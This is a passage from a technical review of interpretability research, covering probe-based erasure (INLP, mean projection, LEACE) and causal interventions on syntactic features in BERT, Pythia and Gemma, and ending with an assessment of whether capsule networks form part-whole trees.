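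They also report that probe accuracy does not predict the effect of erasure. The paper gives the rank correlation as 8.5, which is impossible because correlations range from −1 to 1. Recomputing it from the six properties gives an absolute value of about 0.09, which matches the reported p-value of 0.871. But with only six properties, a correlation would have to be above about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

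The damage follows a different column of the table, the number of directions INLP deleted. The more it deleted, the more accuracy fell, without exception. INLP deletes up to one direction per label in every round, so properties with many labels lose the most directions. For relations to the head, 18 rounds with 41 labels make 738 directions, and BERT's activations have only 768 entries. That left almost nothing, and deleting the same number of random directions did nearly as much damage. If we subtract the damage from random deletion, erasing relations lowered accuracy by 5 points, compared with 44 for detailed parts of speech and 28 for basic ones. Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance.

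The evidence on basic parts of speech is better because the errors are the kind one would expect from a network that has lost information about word classes. After the erasure, with the target words hidden, BERT predicted words like "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it.

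### Deleting fewer directions

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with methods that delete less. *Mean projection* deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had found that one such projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP while changing the word vectors less. LEACE is similar but is proven to remove all the linear information about the labels.

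Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly after targeted erasure, followed by the percentage after random deletion of the same size.

| Method | Relation to head | Detailed part of speech | Basic part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

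With INLP, random deletion now did more harm than erasing relations or detailed parts of speech, so those two results no longer support any conclusion about what BERT needs. For relations, the other methods deleted 41 directions instead of INLP's nominal 779, and deleting that many random directions did almost no harm. Erasing relations with these methods still lowered performance by 7 to 15 points. A refitted probe scored 14.3% on relations, close to the 11.4% from guessing the most common one, so the smaller deletion had removed nearly everything a linear probe could use.

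Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also ran a control from the original study that restores the erased labels and retrains the output step. If erasure removed only the property, accuracy should recover. After grammatical relations were erased, accuracy returned to 97% with mean projection and LEACE but only to 87% with INLP. BERT's last layer therefore seems to use information about grammatical relations, though far less depends on it than the original drop of 87 points suggested. The labels give a word's relation to its head but don't identify the head, so these experiments don't test whether BERT needs the tree's edges.

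### Tasks where the network must need the property

In Jiang's tasks, the probed property is the answer the network has to output. The network must therefore need that property by the last layer, which makes these tasks a good check on the ablation method. If ablating the property at that layer has no effect, the method is faulty.

Jiang erased the property with INLP, one direction at a time, and compared the damage with that from random subspaces of the same dimension. The measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that the network loses:

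relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

If a network falls from 98% to 60% on parity, where chance is 50%, the relative drop is 38/48, or 0.79. The table gives averages over four training runs. The two larger networks are pretrained language models, fine-tuned on the task.

| Network | Task | New probe's accuracy after erasure | Drop from erasure | Drop from random subspace |
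|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer transformer | Parity | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Four-layer Mamba | Parity | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-160M | Parity | 0.538 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M | Parity | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M | Brackets | 0.420 | 0.918 | 0.418 |
| Mamba-130M | Brackets | 0.492 | 0.713 | 0.103 |

This reverses the earlier result for parity. Deleting one direction had suggested that Mamba-130M hardly needed it, but the model lost 0.89 of its relative accuracy after full erasure and almost none after erasure of a random subspace. On parity and the rearrangement task, nine of the ten four-layer combinations lost between 0.78 and 0.98 of their relative accuracy.

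The erasure was often incomplete. In the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 attempts brought new probes down to chance before reaching the limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats those drops as lower bounds. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. On brackets, erasure needed so many directions that random deletion also did harm. In a fairer comparison, which deletes 32 of the four-layer networks' 128 directions, the transformer lost 0.83 from erasure and 0.04 from random deletion.

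One run of the four-layer Mamba is hard to explain. After Jiang deleted 23 directions from the last layer, a new probe scored 0.514 on parity, barely above chance, but the network's answers got no worse. Usually only a normalisation step and the output weights follow that layer. Perhaps the normalisation made parity readable again in a way that a linear probe on the layer itself could not detect.

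Deleting random subspaces is also a fairly weak control because it usually removes only part of any given signal. Deleting 256 random directions out of 768 leaves, on average, two thirds of a signal's squared length, which may be enough for the later layers. Targeted erasure removes particular signals almost entirely. A stricter control would erase another decodable property using the same number of directions and test whether this harms the network as much.

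Jiang also deleted the probe's direction at each layer of the pretrained models in turn. On brackets, the layer where the probe was most accurate was never the layer where deletion did the most damage. In Mamba-130M, probe accuracy peaked at 99.0% in the last of 24 layers. Deleting the direction there reduced performance by 0.7%, compared with 46% four layers earlier. Someone who tested only the layer with the best probe would have concluded that the direction was irrelevant.

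### Bracket depth is only a count

Nested brackets have the same tree structure as nested phrases, but a network can track bracket depth without building a tree, because depth is just the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The strings "([" and "[(" both have depth 2, although the next closing bracket must be "]" after the first and ")" after the second. To get this right, a network needs a *stack*, a record of which brackets are open and in what order. Decoding the depth shows that the network counts, and erasing it can at most show that the network needs the count.

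Jiang's transformers seem to count. All four attention heads in their first layer spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier brackets, which is enough to compute a total. None of the heads focused on the brackets that were still open.

To look for stacks directly, Jiang trained some networks to report the depth and others to report the type of the most recent bracket still open, then used a probe to decode that type from both groups. A probe that only counts brackets could often guess the type, so the test used cases matched for bracket counts and for the last four symbols, on which such guessing scores exactly 50%. In the third of four layers, the probe scored 96% on transformers trained to report the type and 54% on those trained to report the depth. For Mamba, the figures were 80% and 50%. A network can therefore report depth well without a readable record of which bracket is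 open. The difference between the groups did not reappear in pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters, so Jiang limits the claim to the small networks.

### Trees in puzzles and word problems

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied ablation to language models that reason about trees. Each prompt contained a drawing of a small binary tree with numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between two of them, or for a route through three. The main models were versions of Qwen with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained to write out their reasoning before answering. The largest solved 88.5% of the puzzles.

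Dawes and colleagues took the activations at the node numbers in each final answer and reduced them to their ten *principal components*, the directions along which they vary most. They then trained two linear probes, one for the distance between two nodes and one for a node's depth. Both probes scored better against the true tree than against the same tree with its nodes shuffled. Distance probes were more accurate for larger models, and probes did better on puzzles that the model solved. On deeper trees, the distance probe still worked well, but the depth probe's correlation with the true depth was only 0.2 to 0.3.

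Even with shuffled nodes, the distance results could have a simple explanation. On a shortest path, two nodes that are three steps apart in the written answer are also three edges apart in the tree, so for half of the puzzles a probe could get every distance right from the order of the answer alone. Routes through three nodes can double back, so the two distances can differ, and some of the published plots show repeated visits to a node close together. But the researchers chose several of those examples for their quality. As with sentences, a control matched for position would be a better test.

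For the ablation, they combined the five directions of the distance probe with the direction of the depth probe and deleted all six from one layer while the model reasoned and answered:

x′ = (I − P_H)x

where P_H projects an activation x onto the six directions. They compared this with deleting six random directions, the top six principal components of the reasoning text, the top six of the node activations, or the entire activation. Among puzzles that the 14-billion-parameter model had solved, deleting the probes' directions lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the top components of the reasoning text, and somewhat less than deleting those of the node activations.

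Dawes and colleagues take this as evidence that the hierarchy matters to the model. But the probes could only choose among the ten directions with the most variance, so deleting six of those would remove a large part of the node activations, whatever the directions encoded. Deleting six random directions out of thousands removes almost nothing. Choosing the random directions from within the same ten components would make the comparison fairer.

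The results were weaker on less artificial tasks. For GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, another language model judged which steps of a written solution depended on which, and the researchers probed for distances in the resulting graph. In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, deleting the distance directions lowered accuracy on previously solved problems by 5.49 points (about 20 problems), compared with 2.75 points (about 10 problems) for random directions. In a chat model of the same size, the drops were 33.77 and 6.23 points. The researchers attribute the larger effect to the chat model being more fragile, not to a better representation of the hierarchy.

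On HiBench, a set of tasks about hierarchies, they asked the model for the common ancestor of two nodes. After they deleted the probes' directions, the model kept 51.52% of its correct answers, compared with 72.73% after random deletion. But it also corrected enough earlier mistakes that its overall accuracy stayed at 40.24%. If the deletion had removed information the model needed, its overall accuracy would probably have fallen.

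Dawes and colleagues don't report training a new probe after the deletion, and one would probably still have recovered the tree. Their probes did much better with 50 principal components than with 10, so information about the tree extends beyond the six deleted directions. The performance drops can therefore show that the models rely on something in those directions, but not how the models would perform without the tree. The unchanged accuracy on HiBench isn't evidence against the model using the tree, since the model may have used the information that remained.

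### Damage to other information

Deleting a property may remove other information too, even when a refit check confirms that the property is gone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe that separates the labels by the widest possible margin can rely on correlated information even when it doesn't need to.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for words early in the sentence and −1 for late ones, and the second is 1 for subjects and −1 for other words. The second entry is enough to identify subjects. But if all the subjects in the training data come early and all the other words come late, the only activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The probe with the widest margin then weights both entries equally, and deleting the probe's direction turns both activations into (0, 0). A network that used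 only word position would fail after this deletion, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it needed the subject information.

Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in real classifiers. They trained one to detect contradictions between sentences without relying on negation words like "never", then used INLP to erase information about negation. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance, even though it did not rely on negation. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that it did. Random deletion does not guard against this mistake, because random directions do not single out correlated information. Giving the erased labels back is a better safeguard, though a label that correlates with the lost information can partly replace that information.

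Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". They altered BERT's encoding of whether the subject is singular or plural, then checked what had changed with separate probes. *Completeness* is high if the encoding of the subject's number changed as intended. *Selectivity*, which here is unrelated to control tasks, is high if the encoding of the nearby noun's number stayed the same. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either score is low.

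| Method, at BERT's last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (deletes the number) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep (switches the number) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient-based rewriting, best of three versions | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the checking probe still gave one of the two numbers a probability of about 83% on average, where complete erasure would give 50%. AlterRep uses the same probes but pushes each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries instead of flattening it onto them. It succeeded completely. Gradient-based rewriting was the most reliable approach in the first nine of BERT's 12 layers.

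Canby and colleagues trained the checking probes on unaltered activations, in which every subject is singular or plural, so this low score for deletion is not a failed refit check. A subject with no grammatical number is unlike anything in the probes' training data, and their confident predictions may reflect unfamiliar input more than surviving information. The researchers consider this a problem with deletion itself, since no English sentence has a subject without number. Switching the number at least produces something that a real sentence could express.

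*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out a trade-off between the two scores, because more powerful interventions may be more complete but tend to damage more of the other information. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used the same scores to compare methods of switching a property in Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. Its new method was perfectly complete, and it was the most reliable in all but one set of tests.

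### Information that survives linear erasure

INLP, mean projection and LEACE are all designed to stop linear probes from recovering a property, but the layers of a network are not linear. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, about chance for two categories. A small non-linear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. If the later layers of a language model can also recover an erased property, the model's accuracy may hold up even though it uses that property. Methods for non-linear erasure exist, but Jiang notes that protection against one non-linear probe has not protected against others.

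Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier one has lost. Elazar and colleagues erased information about basic parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers above. When they erased it from one of the first seven layers and the words were visible, the new probes scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. When they erased it from an upper layer, the scores fell by 17 to 46 points. An early deletion may therefore have little effect even if the network uses the property, because later layers can work it out again from the words. Repeating the refit check at later layers would show whether this had happened.

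### Suppressing structure during training

All these experiments damage a trained network without giving it a chance to adapt. Chen and colleagues argue that such a test can mislead in either direction. A structure might form early in training and later become useless, but remain so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it causes damage. Or the network might need a structure to learn grammar but not afterwards.

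Their experiment on attention between grammatically linked words in BERT avoids this problem by intervening during training. They added a term to the usual training loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here L_MLM is the error in predicting hidden words, the sums run over each word xᵢ and its dependents xⱼ, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises attention along the edges of the tree, and a negative λ rewards it. The penalty does not use a probe, so it does not depend on whether a probe's directions capture the whole structure.

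Chen and colleagues found that the penalty's effect depended on how long they kept it in place. Keeping it throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy, but lifting it after 3,000 steps left accuracy at 0.75, no lower than after ordinary training. This second model also predicted hidden words slightly better than one trained normally, although the advantage faded with longer training. When they lifted the penalty much later, syntactic attention never made its usual sudden appearance.

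Chen and colleagues explain this as competition between syntactic attention and another strategy. At around 6,000 steps, the penalised models improved abruptly by using the other strategy, which seems to depend less on which words are near each other. A short delay lets a model benefit from that strategy before it develops syntactic attention, while a long delay commits the model to the other strategy. Lifting the penalty during the abrupt improvement gave the worst results.

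The models that never developed syntactic attention still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing gives 0.50, so they reached about 70% of the usual above-chance accuracy. BERT can evidently learn much of what BLiMP tests without syntactic attention, and no ablation of the finished model could have revealed this.

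## Do models use whole trees or narrower features?

A tree contains many edges, and a model may use only a few of them. Researchers have often produced larger effects by editing a single grammatical feature than by editing a whole tree. They usually choose the subject's number (singular or plural), which determines the form of the verb.

### Editing the subject's number

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. They trained probes to predict from its activations whether the main verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. The researchers therefore changed the activations slightly just after the subject, to move the probe's prediction towards the correct number, and then let the LSTM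 process the rest of the sentence.

Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions of them, while predictions for other words hardly changed. The test set has only 41 ordinary sentences, with nine nonsense variants of each, so the gains amount to 3 and 18 sentences. The researchers also supplied the correct grammatical number. The result therefore shows that the LSTM can use number in the form the probe reads, but not that it normally does.

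In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) instead used INLP to erase number from BERT, either at the subject or at the masked verb that BERT had to fill in. The table shows how many percentage points of agreement accuracy BERT lost.

| Layer of the erasure | Erased at the subject | Erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
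| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Deleting the same number of random directions caused a drop of at most 1 point in any of these layers. BERT evidently moves grammatical number from the subject to the verb's position by about layer 8. In the last four layers, a linear probe can still read the subject's number almost perfectly at the subject, but erasing it there doesn't affect the verb, so the model no longer uses it there.

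Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention between words. Performance fell by about 10 points when the verb's position could not attend to the subject, and by up to 40 when no word could. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed number in BERT. They used sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy", with "is" hidden, and changed each activation h to

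h̃ = h − α Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ

where the bⱼ are directions found with INLP and λⱼ measures how far h extends along each one. Setting α to 1 deletes number, and setting it to 2 gives the mirror image. The largest effect came from eight directions and α = 5, which puts the activation four times as far out on the opposite side.

Before the edit, BERT chose the correct verb form in 91.7% of sentences. After the edit to all words at layer 8, it chose the wrong form in 84.6%. Deleting the encoding could at most have reduced BERT to guessing, so this reversal is much stronger evidence that BERT uses it. The edit moves activations so far that they may be unnatural, but it did not make BERT worse at predicting words other than nouns and verbs. The same edit along eight random directions multiplied BERT's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8 on average.

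Editing only the subject worked in some sentences and not in others. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular, and reversing its number in any layer up to the sixth made BERT wrong almost every time. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is also singular. Reversing the number of "author" had no effect there, either alone or together with "admires", because BERT had spread the information to other words. An edit to one word can therefore fail even when the model uses the feature.

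### One number signal in two languages

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, can show which components carry such a feature. If a component carries the subject's number, copying its output from a sentence with a singular subject into the plural version should strongly shift the model's preference from "have" towards "has".

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used this method on Gemma 2B, a next-word model from Google. Patching one attention head in layer 13 had a larger effect than patching any other head. Its output at the last word before the verb varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. A single unit later in the same layer responds to this signal. Positive values of the unit raise the scores of plural verbs such as "are" and "were",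 and negative values raise those of "is" and "has".

The same head had the largest effect in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found in English sentences to the head's output in Spanish ones. This switched the model's average preference to the plural verb when the subject was singular, and subtracting the direction switched it to the singular verb when the subject was plural. In one example, the top predictions changed from "era", "es" and "fue" to "son" and "eran", while most of the other likely words stayed the same. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B have similar heads, but in Gemma 2 2B, steering with the English direction fully reversed the preference only for plural subjects.

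This is a detailed account of how a model gets from a stored grammatical number to a verb form, but it covers only two related languages and one family of models. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) makes a wider comparison that includes languages such as Swedish, whose present-tense verbs do not change with the subject. These languages are a useful control, because a component that responds to a change of subject in them cannot be choosing the verb's form.

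The account doesn't explain how the model finds the subject. The head in layer 13 attends broadly over the sentence, so it probably collects the subject's grammatical number from what earlier layers have computed. The other experiments on number have the same gap, because they change the number a model has stored but not which noun the verb agrees with, and only selecting that noun requires syntax.

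### Inside or outside a relative clause

A relative clause is a clause that describes a noun, like "the officers love" in "The skater the officers love is happy". To choose "is", a model has to represent the verb as outside that clause. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) edited this feature with AlterRep, which pushes an activation across a probe's boundary. If BERT represents the hidden verb as inside the clause, it should predict "are", to agree with "officers".

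To keep grammatical number out of the edit, the researchers put all the verbs in the probes' training sentences in the past tense, which has the same form for singular and plural subjects. They also matched the words in sentences with and without relative clauses. For example, "liked the book" is part of a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

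In BERT-base, the edit raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 points, from about 8% to about 22%. The reverse edit, which marks the verb as outside the clause, lowered it by at most 2 points, though there was little room for improvement. In sentences that BERT had got wrong, the reverse edit lowered the error by up to 16 points. As predicted, the edits made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along random directions did not produce this pattern.

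Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the others, but less strongly, which suggests that BERT represents relative clauses in a partly general way. Interventions had an effect only in the middle layers, although probes could decode the feature at every layer.

The effect is far smaller than the reversal Hao and Linzen achieved with grammatical number, and BERT still usually chose the correct verb. But this edit changes which noun the verb agrees with, so it gives better evidence that BERT uses sentence structure. The feature has only two values, inside or outside a relative clause. Ravfogel and colleagues left out relative clauses nested inside others, which they note would need a number for the depth of nesting.

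### Fillers and gaps

In a *filler-gap construction*, a word or phrase appears away from its usual position. In "I know who the man liked", the filler "who" is the object of "liked", which leaves a gap after the verb where an object would normally go. A model that tracks the filler should predict that the sentence ends after "liked". After "I know that the man liked", it should predict an object such as "him".

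Many constructions have this property.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him. |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy. |

Linguists often explain them all by one mechanism. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models also treat them alike. They studied seven constructions in three versions of Pythia, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and used a trained form of patching called *distributed alignment search*. It changes an activation b from a sentence without a gap to

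b + (s · a − b · a)a

where s is the matching activation from a sentence with a gap and a is a direction of length 1. If b = (2, 5), s = (−1, 3) and a = (1, 0), the result is (−1, 5), so only the part along a comes from the other sentence. Training chooses the a that best makes the model continue as if there were a gap.

Directions trained on some constructions also worked on constructions not used in training. In one-clause sentences, the effect at every word position was significantly larger than for either of two controls. One control was subject–verb agreement. The other required the same choice between a full stop and "him", but the choice depended on whether a verb normally takes an object. A direction that simply made full stops more likely would therefore have worked on that control too.

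The transfer had limits that a single abstract rule would not predict. It was weaker between "who" and "what", even within one construction. A direction trained on one-clause sentences lost most of its effect in the middle of two-clause sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", and regained it only towards the final verb. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) applied the method to a small model trained on about as many words as a child hears by the age of 12. They concluded that the model may share a mechanism between questions and topicalisation, but one that varies with the particular words and is less general than linguists propose.

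Some of these limits may come from the method, which searches for whatever direction changes the output. This leaves it open to the objections that Makelov and colleagues raised, and it can also overfit its training sentences. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, compared it with ordinary patching, which involves no training. They patched each attention head of Pythia 1B separately in the same seven constructions. The same three middle-layer heads stood out in all seven, while a control about capital cities showed a different pattern. Pythia 1B also relied on these three heads for 20 questions taken from real text. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models had a small set of shared heads too.

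Kumon and Yanaka then repeated the tests with new vocabulary and new sentence templates. Ordinary patching gave the same overall result as before. The trained directions did not carry over, even though each had worked on a held-out construction when the vocabulary was familiar. This weakens the earlier evidence for a shared *direction*, since Boguraev and colleagues reused words between training and testing. The evidence from the heads still independently supports the claim that the constructions share a mechanism.

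Not every grammatical pattern has shared heads. Words like "any" and "ever" usually need a context such as a negation or a question. Kumon and Yanaka examined eight such contexts and found that the components that mattered varied between them. They suggest that these words depend on meaning as well as syntax, in ways that vary with the context.

Finally, they amplified the three heads by up to 50%. On BLiMP, accuracy rose on most of the filler-gap sets that had room for improvement, including sets with kinds of gap they had not used to find the heads. It also rose on other phenomena, such as clauses nested in the middle of other clauses and agreement across an attractor. Amplifying the corresponding heads in a version of Gemma 3 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Kumon and Yanaka think the heads may handle hierarchical relations more generally.

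### Swapping a verb and measuring distances

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* found that the structural probe's distances vary with the type of clause, then used patching to test whether the main verb causes this variation. The researchers ran a model on "What did she expect him to eat?" and replaced the activation at "expect" with the one at "think" from "What did she think he ate?". The words of the first question stayed the same, so neither the extra "to" nor the form of "him" could explain a change in distance.

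On their account, the swap should move "what" further from "him" and bring "him" closer to "eat". The opposite swap should reverse both changes. All four changes had the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. If the directions were independent coin flips, about one model in 16 would show all four, though results within a model are unlikely to be independent. The shifts were typically 0.2 to 0.6, compared with ordinary distances of 2 to 3. Swapping in a verb that takes the same type of clause had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

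Five models departed from the prediction in at least one respect, and the researchers can't explain why these five differed from the rest. The swapped verb no longer fits the clause after it, which might disturb the activations, but this mismatch occurs in both swaps and so doesn't explain why the changes reverse. The experiment is good evidence that the main verb shapes how most of these models encode the following clause. It doesn't show that the models use this encoding, because it measured probe distances, not predicted words, and the researchers leave that question open.

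### Pieces of a tree, or enough without one?

These results fit two accounts of what the models compute. In the first, the features are parts of a tree, and a model that had the tree could derive all three features from it. The grammatical number stored at the verb is that of the noun attached to it. The inside–outside feature records whether the verb belongs to the part of the tree under "skater", and the filler feature records that some word has not yet been placed in the tree.

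Several findings favour this account. Directions for relative clauses work across sentences that look quite different. So do attention heads for filler-gap constructions, and these heads also help with grammatical patterns that have no gap. Tucker and colleagues' counterfactual parses shifted BERT's predictions even where grammatical number could not affect the answer.

On the second account, the model keeps a few separate records and never assembles them into a tree. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", it stores "singular" at "skater". At "that", it records that a relative clause has begun and that a filler still needs a place in it, so it keeps the number of "officers" separate. "Love" has no object after it, so the filler takes that place and the clause ends. The model then uses the number stored at "skater" to predict "is". It doesn't need to represent where an adverb attaches,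 or most of the other edges that count towards a probe's UUAS.

This account better explains the limits on transfer. A single tree-based mechanism should work about equally well whether the filler is "who" or "what", and whether or not another clause intervenes. Hao and Linzen also suggest that, without redundant cues, BERT treats number as a property of the subject noun rather than of the sentence. Transformers also do not always learn a tree-based rule when the training data allow one. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) trained them to change past-tense sentences to the present, using examples where agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun gave the same verb form. On sentences like "My newt near the elephants ran", where the two rules conflict, the transformers favoured agreement with the nearest noun.

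The causal evidence therefore confirms that models use several narrow features, but it does not show that they use whole trees. The narrow-feature account explains most of these experiments with fewer assumptions, but this is partly because most of the test sentences can be solved with one or two records.

### Results that would separate the two accounts

Deeper nesting can make the records insufficient. In "The skater that the officers that the coach admires love is happy", a model needs to match three subjects to three verbs, and a two-valued feature cannot distinguish all three. If an edit to the middle clause changed "love" but not "admires" or "is", the model would have to be keeping the levels separate. That still wouldn't show that it uses a whole tree, because it could reserve one record for each of a few levels. People also struggle with three levels, so a model's errors there would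 be weak evidence.

A better test would use the way attachments in a tree constrain each other. For example, "He filmed the bride with the camera in ____" has two readings. If the bride has the camera, the phrase about her is still open, and the sentence can continue with "a white dress". If he used the camera to film her, that phrase has closed, and a continuation such as "the garden" becomes more likely. A researcher could edit only the model's representation of where "with the camera" attaches, leave the activation at "in" unedited, and compare how likely the two continuations are.

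If the model has an interconnected tree, the edit should change both its answer to "Who had the camera?" and its expectations about the next phrase. If it has separate records, the edit could change the answer without changing those expectations. Grammatical number can't account for the changes, since "bride" and "camera" are both singular, and the words are the same under both parses. The researcher would need to check with new probes that the edit had not altered other features of "bride", such as the fact that a bride is likely to wear a dress. If the edit had no effect, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might also encode the same information elsewhere. But if it changed both the answer and the expectations across many sentences with different kinds of attachment, a separate record for each construction would be hard to defend as the explanation.

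## Do vision networks form part-whole trees?

Some researchers have designed vision networks with a specific place to represent a part-whole tree, which makes it easier to check whether one forms than in BERT or GPT-2.

Researchers had psychological reasons to expect trees. Hinton argues that people see an object as parts placed within a frame of reference that belongs to the object. In his demonstration, people imagine a cube standing on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above it, and point to the remaining corners. They typically point to four, arranged in a square about halfway up, although there are six. They seem unable to use their usual description of the cube when its vertical axis is unfamiliar.

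Part-whole descriptions would also be useful to a network. A nose has the same place on a face from every camera angle, so a network that stored this relationship would not have to learn each view separately. But the network would have to represent a different tree for each image using the same fixed set of units.

### Capsules and routing

*Capsule networks* deal with this by permanently reserving a group of units, called a capsule, for each type of part or object. The capsule's outputs form a vector whose length represents the probability that the part is present and whose direction represents properties such as position, size and orientation. If the face turns, the nose capsule's vector should change direction but not length.

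Sabour, Frosst and Hinton built the best-known version, CapsNet, in 2017. Its capsules form layers, with parts in the lower layers and wholes in the higher ones. A procedure called *routing* connects them separately for each image. If uᵢ is the vector of part i, the steps are:

1. Multiply uᵢ by a learned matrix for each whole j. The result, ûᵢⱼ, is a "vote" for what the vector of whole j should be if part i belongs to it.
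2. Turn the scores bᵢⱼ into weights that add up to 1 for each part: cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ).
3. Add up the weighted votes for each whole and shrink the sum to a length below 1. This gives the whole's vector, vⱼ.
4. Add ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ to bᵢⱼ, so that the weight grows where a vote agrees with the result. Return to step 2.

Suppose a nose and a mouth could each belong to a face or a clock. Both vote (1, 0) for the face, but their votes for the clock are (0, 1) and (0, −1). With all the weights at 0.5, the weighted votes for the face add up to (1, 0) and those for the clock cancel out. If step 3 turns a length L into 1 − e^(−L), the face's vector has length 0.63. Each part's weight to the face then rises to 0.65, and to 0.80 after another round.

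It was natural to read these weights as a parse tree. Since the weights leaving a part add up to 1, cᵢⱼ looks like the probability that j is the parent of i, and keeping the strongest connection from each active capsule gives a tree. Routing recomputes the weights for every image, so a fixed network could in principle form a different tree for each one.

### Looking for the tree in the weights

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues tested this reading on 121 network designs in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023). They trained 81 on handwritten digits and 40 on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. The digit networks learned from ordinary digits at random positions until they classified 99.2% of new ones correctly. The researchers then examined these networks on AffNIST, a set of rotated, stretched and shifted digits.

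If the weights encode trees, a capsule for a stroke that occurs in several shapes should have different parents in different images. To measure this, the researchers calculated the standard deviation sⱼ of a capsule's weight to each possible parent across all the images. With n possible parents, the capsule's score is

Σⱼ sⱼ / √((1/n)(1 − 1/n))

The score equals n if the capsule has exactly one parent in each image and has every possible parent equally often. The paper's name for this score, "expected number of targets", is misleading because a capsule whose parent never changed would score 0. So the table also gives the score of a capsule that switches evenly between two parents, for comparison. The network has five layers of capsules, and the results are averages over ten training runs.

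| Connection | Possible parents | Measured score | Even switching between two parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 to 2 | 14.9 | 4.50 | 4.0 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 7.0 | 1.72 | 2.9 |
| Layer 3 to 4 | 5.9 | 1.79 | 2.7 |
| Layer 4 to 5 | 10.0 | 3.78 | 3.3 |

The weights between the middle layers varied less than they would if each capsule alternated between two parents. The weights into the final layer varied more, probably because training directly optimizes that layer to tell digits apart.

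The capsules didn't behave like parts either. Every first-layer capsule was active for every image, so none could show whether a part was present. In the fourth layer, 63% of the capsules were dead, meaning they stayed close to zero for all images, and in one layer of a larger network, 29 of 32 were dead. During training, a short capsule vector leads to only small changes in the capsule's weights, and small weights lead to only small changes in the vector, so a dead capsule never recovers. Rotating or shifting a digit also changed the vectors' lengths, when it should have changed only their directions.

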